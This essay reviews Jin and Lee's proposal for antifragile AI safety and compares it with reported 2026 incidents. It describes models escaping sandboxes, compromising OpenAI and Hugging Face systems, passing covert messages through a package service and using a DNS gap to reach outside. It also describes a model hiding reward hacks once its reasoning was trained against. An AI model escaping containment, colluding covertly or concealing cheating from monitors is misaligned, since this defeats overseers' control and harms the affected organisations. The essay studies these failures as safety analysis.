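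Jin and Lee offer a checklist for spotting fragility. They would worry about a team that

- relies on one final test or certificate;
- says nothing about how threats, or the model itself, will change;
- treats attackers as fixed, or keeps outsiders from testing beyond the known cases;
- collects no feedback after release.

These signs describe developers' habits, not how well the system works. The program-code filter that never leaked a secret would still look suspicious if its designers didn't plan to update it. A company could monitor its chatbot daily and invite outsiders every month, but still release a worse model each year.

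Jin and Lee then recommend nine strategies, which fall into four groups. One strategy, "backtracking", lets a model that detects its own mistake partway through an answer return to the last sound point and try another route. For example, a chatbot that has started to explain how to make a poison could drop the sentence and refuse. Jin and Lee concede that this mainly rescues the answer in progress, which is resilience. It comes closer to antifragility if the model also learns from its recoveries.

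Three strategies concern testing. Developers would attack their own systems regularly, publish their test protocols and invite outside red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses). They would use sandboxes (isolated test environments) to explore situations they think impossible. And they would replace fixed benchmarks with ones they keep updating with new attacks, on the assumption that attackers improve.

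Four more recommendations concern what happens after release. Developers would add each discovery to their perceived model, review the system at set intervals, prepare fallback modes for anomalies and track dynamic regret. For example, a cybersecurity program could collect records of near misses from a new kind of break-in and add them to its simulation, so that later versions have to handle it.

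The ninth strategy is to share failures, possibly through an AI version of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public list of known software flaws. Jin and Lee don't rank the strategies or estimate how much any of them would reduce risk.

### Is this different from what developers already do?

In adversarial training, developers find inputs that fool a model and train it to handle them. Jin and Lee object that this usually happens in separate rounds between versions, which can turn into "whack-a-mole". Continual learning teaches a model new tasks without making it forget old ones, but it doesn't seek out extreme and dangerous cases. Red teams seek them out, but Jin and Lee think relying on people limits how fast and how widely a system can adapt.

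Jin and Lee want a system that looks for stressors, adapts continuously (perhaps automatically) and learns from one failure how to resist related ones. That last ability matters most. Suppose attackers get past a chatbot's safeguards by writing their requests in Welsh, and developers train it to refuse those requests. If it then refuses them in Basque too, the repair has generalised rather than only blocking requests in Welsh.

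But Jin and Lee don't explain in any of their nine strategies how to make repairs generalise, and adversarial training could in principle achieve that too. They set a more ambitious goal but don't offer a different method. They acknowledge that benchmarks such as Dynabench, for which people write examples that fool current models, already provide part of what they want.

Their point about the speed of human testers is also out of date. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (August 2026) reported that OpenAI was investing in models that continuously probe its research systems with simulated attacks.

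### Two escapes at OpenAI

OpenAI had a pressing reason to do so. In July, it was internally testing its models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around the controls that isolated them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, which nobody had told them to target.

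According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), the agents wrote files to an internal service that supplied software packages, using it to leave messages for one another even though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They also reached the internet through it. The service became unstable and stopped working on July 4, and OpenAI began treating the matter as a security incident the next day.

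In August OpenAI said it was tightening the isolation of its models, had paused some training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run. On September 20 another model still escaped. During a training task that involved searching, it exploited a gap in the handling of DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the job. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the kill switch had failed.

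OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added blocks in two independent layers. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes the rebuilt system. According to 日本時事新聞, frontier models now train without an internet connection, behind three layers of isolation, and teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break out. These teams have found ways to escape hardened virtual machines (simulated computers that separate a program from the real machine), reach the internet by new paths and communicate between isolated tasks, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

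This is close to what Jin and Lee recommend, and some of it seems to have worked. Monitoring caught the September escape quickly, and the company now has a better way to stop a job. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. That figure isn't directly comparable with September's two and a half hours, which included the time people took to investigate and decide. Even in 35 seconds, though, a large team of agents can do a lot. OpenAI has used 10,000 agents on a mathematics problem, and a team that size could do up to 97 hours of combined work before the halt took effect.

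Detecting attacks faster doesn't necessarily mean that fewer succeed. To find out whether repairs make successful attacks rarer or harder, OpenAI could record how many attempts, or how much computing, each one takes. It would need to test the old and new defences with the same attacking model, because a stronger attacker could hide the benefit of a repair. It would also need to try attacks that the repairs didn't target, to check whether the repairs help against new attacks as well as old ones.

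OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a clearer example of the slow loop. A small group of staff used a model built for long tasks and saw new kinds of failure that the company's pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from those failures. This supports Jin and Lee's claim that developers learn things from use that they don't learn from a fixed set of tests.

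### Who hears about a failure?

Other developers can learn from an escape only if they hear about it. Jin and Lee admit that publishing a new attack may help criminals before anyone has a fix. They favour the usual practice in cybersecurity, where researchers tell the affected company privately, give it a short time to fix the flaw and then publish. For nuclear systems and other critical infrastructure, several organisations might have to agree on an embargo. Companies with confidential data could share cleaned-up descriptions of attacks within a trusted group. A bank, for instance, could name the type of attack without releasing its transaction records.

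A register would be harder to run for AI than for ordinary software. A software flaw usually affects particular versions of a program, and a patch can fix it. A jailbreak may work on several companies' models, succeed only some of the time and start working again after an update. An AI register would therefore need success rates for each version, and someone would have to keep rerunning old attacks. Jin and Lee want systematic rechecking but admit that such work takes computing power and skills that many laboratories lack. They suggest shared funding and open test platforms.

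Companies have started to publish some of their own failures. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, September 2026) reported that the company was also introducing an internal process for reporting safety problems. According to 日本時事新聞, any employee can propose an incident for publication, and an internal safety group settles any disagreements. OpenAI says it investigates safeguard failures even when they cause no harm, which should include the near misses that Jin and Lee value.

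But OpenAI chooses what to publish, so outsiders can't tell from six disclosures how many incidents occurred. A higher number next year could mean more failures or more honest reporting. A shared register with common rules would make the numbers easier to interpret.

### Jin's work on industrial attacks

Jin has also tried to build systems that cope with new threats. Jin's slides, *Robustness → Antifragility*, describe a detector for unseen attacks on industrial control systems, the computers that run equipment such as power grids. Nobody has labelled examples of a new attack, so several simple classifiers roughly label the incoming data. A pretrained transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, then uses those labels as examples to classify the data itself, without further training. The detector caught roughly 85% of attacks. Jin planned a field test for the last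 quarter of 2025.

The usefulness of that figure depends on how often the detector raises false alarms. Suppose 100 of a million readings come from attacks. The detector would catch 85 of them, but if it also flagged 1% of harmless readings, operators would face about 10,000 false alarms. If it flagged only 0.01%, they would face about 100, and nearly half of all alarms would be real.

Even an excellent detector of this kind might not be antifragile. Its network stays the same after an attack, so catching one doesn't by itself make it better at catching the next. Jin describes another project that is closer to being antifragile. It uses experience from many tasks to choose a safe starting policy, so a system can learn a new task quickly with fewer violations of its safety limits. One application is restoring electricity to critical users.

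### What if a failure can't be undone?

People can learn from a failure only if somebody survives it and can repair the damage. To limit this risk, Jin and Lee say most experiments should take place in simulations, isolated hospital wards or separate test networks. When developers have to test in the real world, they should start with a few users or a less critical task, get users' consent and have a fallback ready.

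The July break-in is a problem for this answer because the safety test itself caused it. Anthropic's testers had a similar problem when machines they believed were offline turned out to have internet access. A sandbox can fail like any other safeguard, and testers may rely on it most when they have switched other safeguards off. Disconnecting the machines is safer than filtering their traffic, if somebody checks that they are disconnected.

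Staged release works best when harm grows with the number of users. If a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice to one user in 1,000, a trial with 10,000 people would harm about ten of them, while a release to ten million would harm about 10,000. But a model that helps one person make a biological weapon could cause a catastrophe during the trial.

A small group of users may also have unusually powerful access. Before public release, OpenAI lets its staff use new models outside the sandbox, where the models can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI regards this step as a major change in risk. OpenAI requires alignment tests first and monitors all use. Those precautions are sensible, but they have to work the first time if the possible harm is irreversible. Jin and Lee are right to keep conventional safeguards, which matter more for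 such harms than anything developers could learn afterwards.

### Can correction teach a model to hide?

Developers can correct only the failures they see, so training may reward a model for concealing them. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about a small training run that put pressure on a model's written reasoning. In that run, hacking-related words fell by 61%, while the share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The model kept cheating, since features of its solutions that Google associates with reward hacking became 26% more common. In a comparable run without that pressure, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

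A team that counted only admitted hacks would have seen its measured regret fall and might have called the system antifragile. Jin and Lee don't discuss this danger, and their advice to integrate every discovery into development could make it worse.

A partial remedy is to keep some sources of evidence out of training. Developers could train against the cheating they find in a model's finished work, but use its written reasoning only for monitoring. OpenAI checks how easy its models are to monitor during training and before release. The drawback of keeping evidence out of training is that developers have to resist training away a problem they can plainly see.

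### Can a safety assessment keep up?

A system that keeps changing may soon differ from the one its developers last assessed, so Jin and Lee propose repeating the assessment at set intervals. For training, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) goes further by proposing to require structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It treats a full safety case (an evidence-based argument about risk, as used in aviation) as an aspiration for now.

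Two position papers at ICML 2026 take up the same problem. In one, *Position: Safe AI Should be Resistant and Resilient in an Evolving World*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that safety should develop alongside capability, and they use biological immunity as their model. By "resistance" they mean withstanding known threats. Their "resilience" includes growing stronger under attack, so it is close to what Jin and Lee call antifragility.

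Jin and Lee propose a system with a fast model that responds immediately and a slow one that analyses new or complicated risks. In a "safety wind tunnel", an attacker looks for weaknesses and a verifier turns the results into lessons. In their slides, Sun and colleagues argue by induction that a system will remain safe if it is verifiably safe at the start and every update preserves safety. The slides also include a way to reset the system and recover.

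The logic is valid, but the second step is extremely hard to satisfy. If each update independently had a 99.9% chance of preserving safety, the chance that all 1,000 updates in a series preserved it would be about 37%. A reset could restore an earlier version of the model, but it couldn't retrieve stolen data or make the old version safe against new attacks.

*Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (2026) urges more caution about agents that keep generating new behaviour indefinitely without human direction. Such agents may become unpredictable, develop harmful aims or outgrow the controls people designed for them, so researchers should examine these risks before large-scale deployment. In a 2025 workshop paper, *Safety Is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues made a similar case.

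Developers could learn from attacks continuously and still release each change only after a fresh assessment. This is compatible with most of Jin and Lee's advice, such as outside testing and shared reports of failures, but conflicts with their hope for continuous, perhaps automated, adaptation. Although they criticise adversarial training for improving models in separate rounds, those rounds give developers a fixed version to examine before anyone uses it. Developers would respond more slowly to new attacks, but they would know that they had assessed the version in use.
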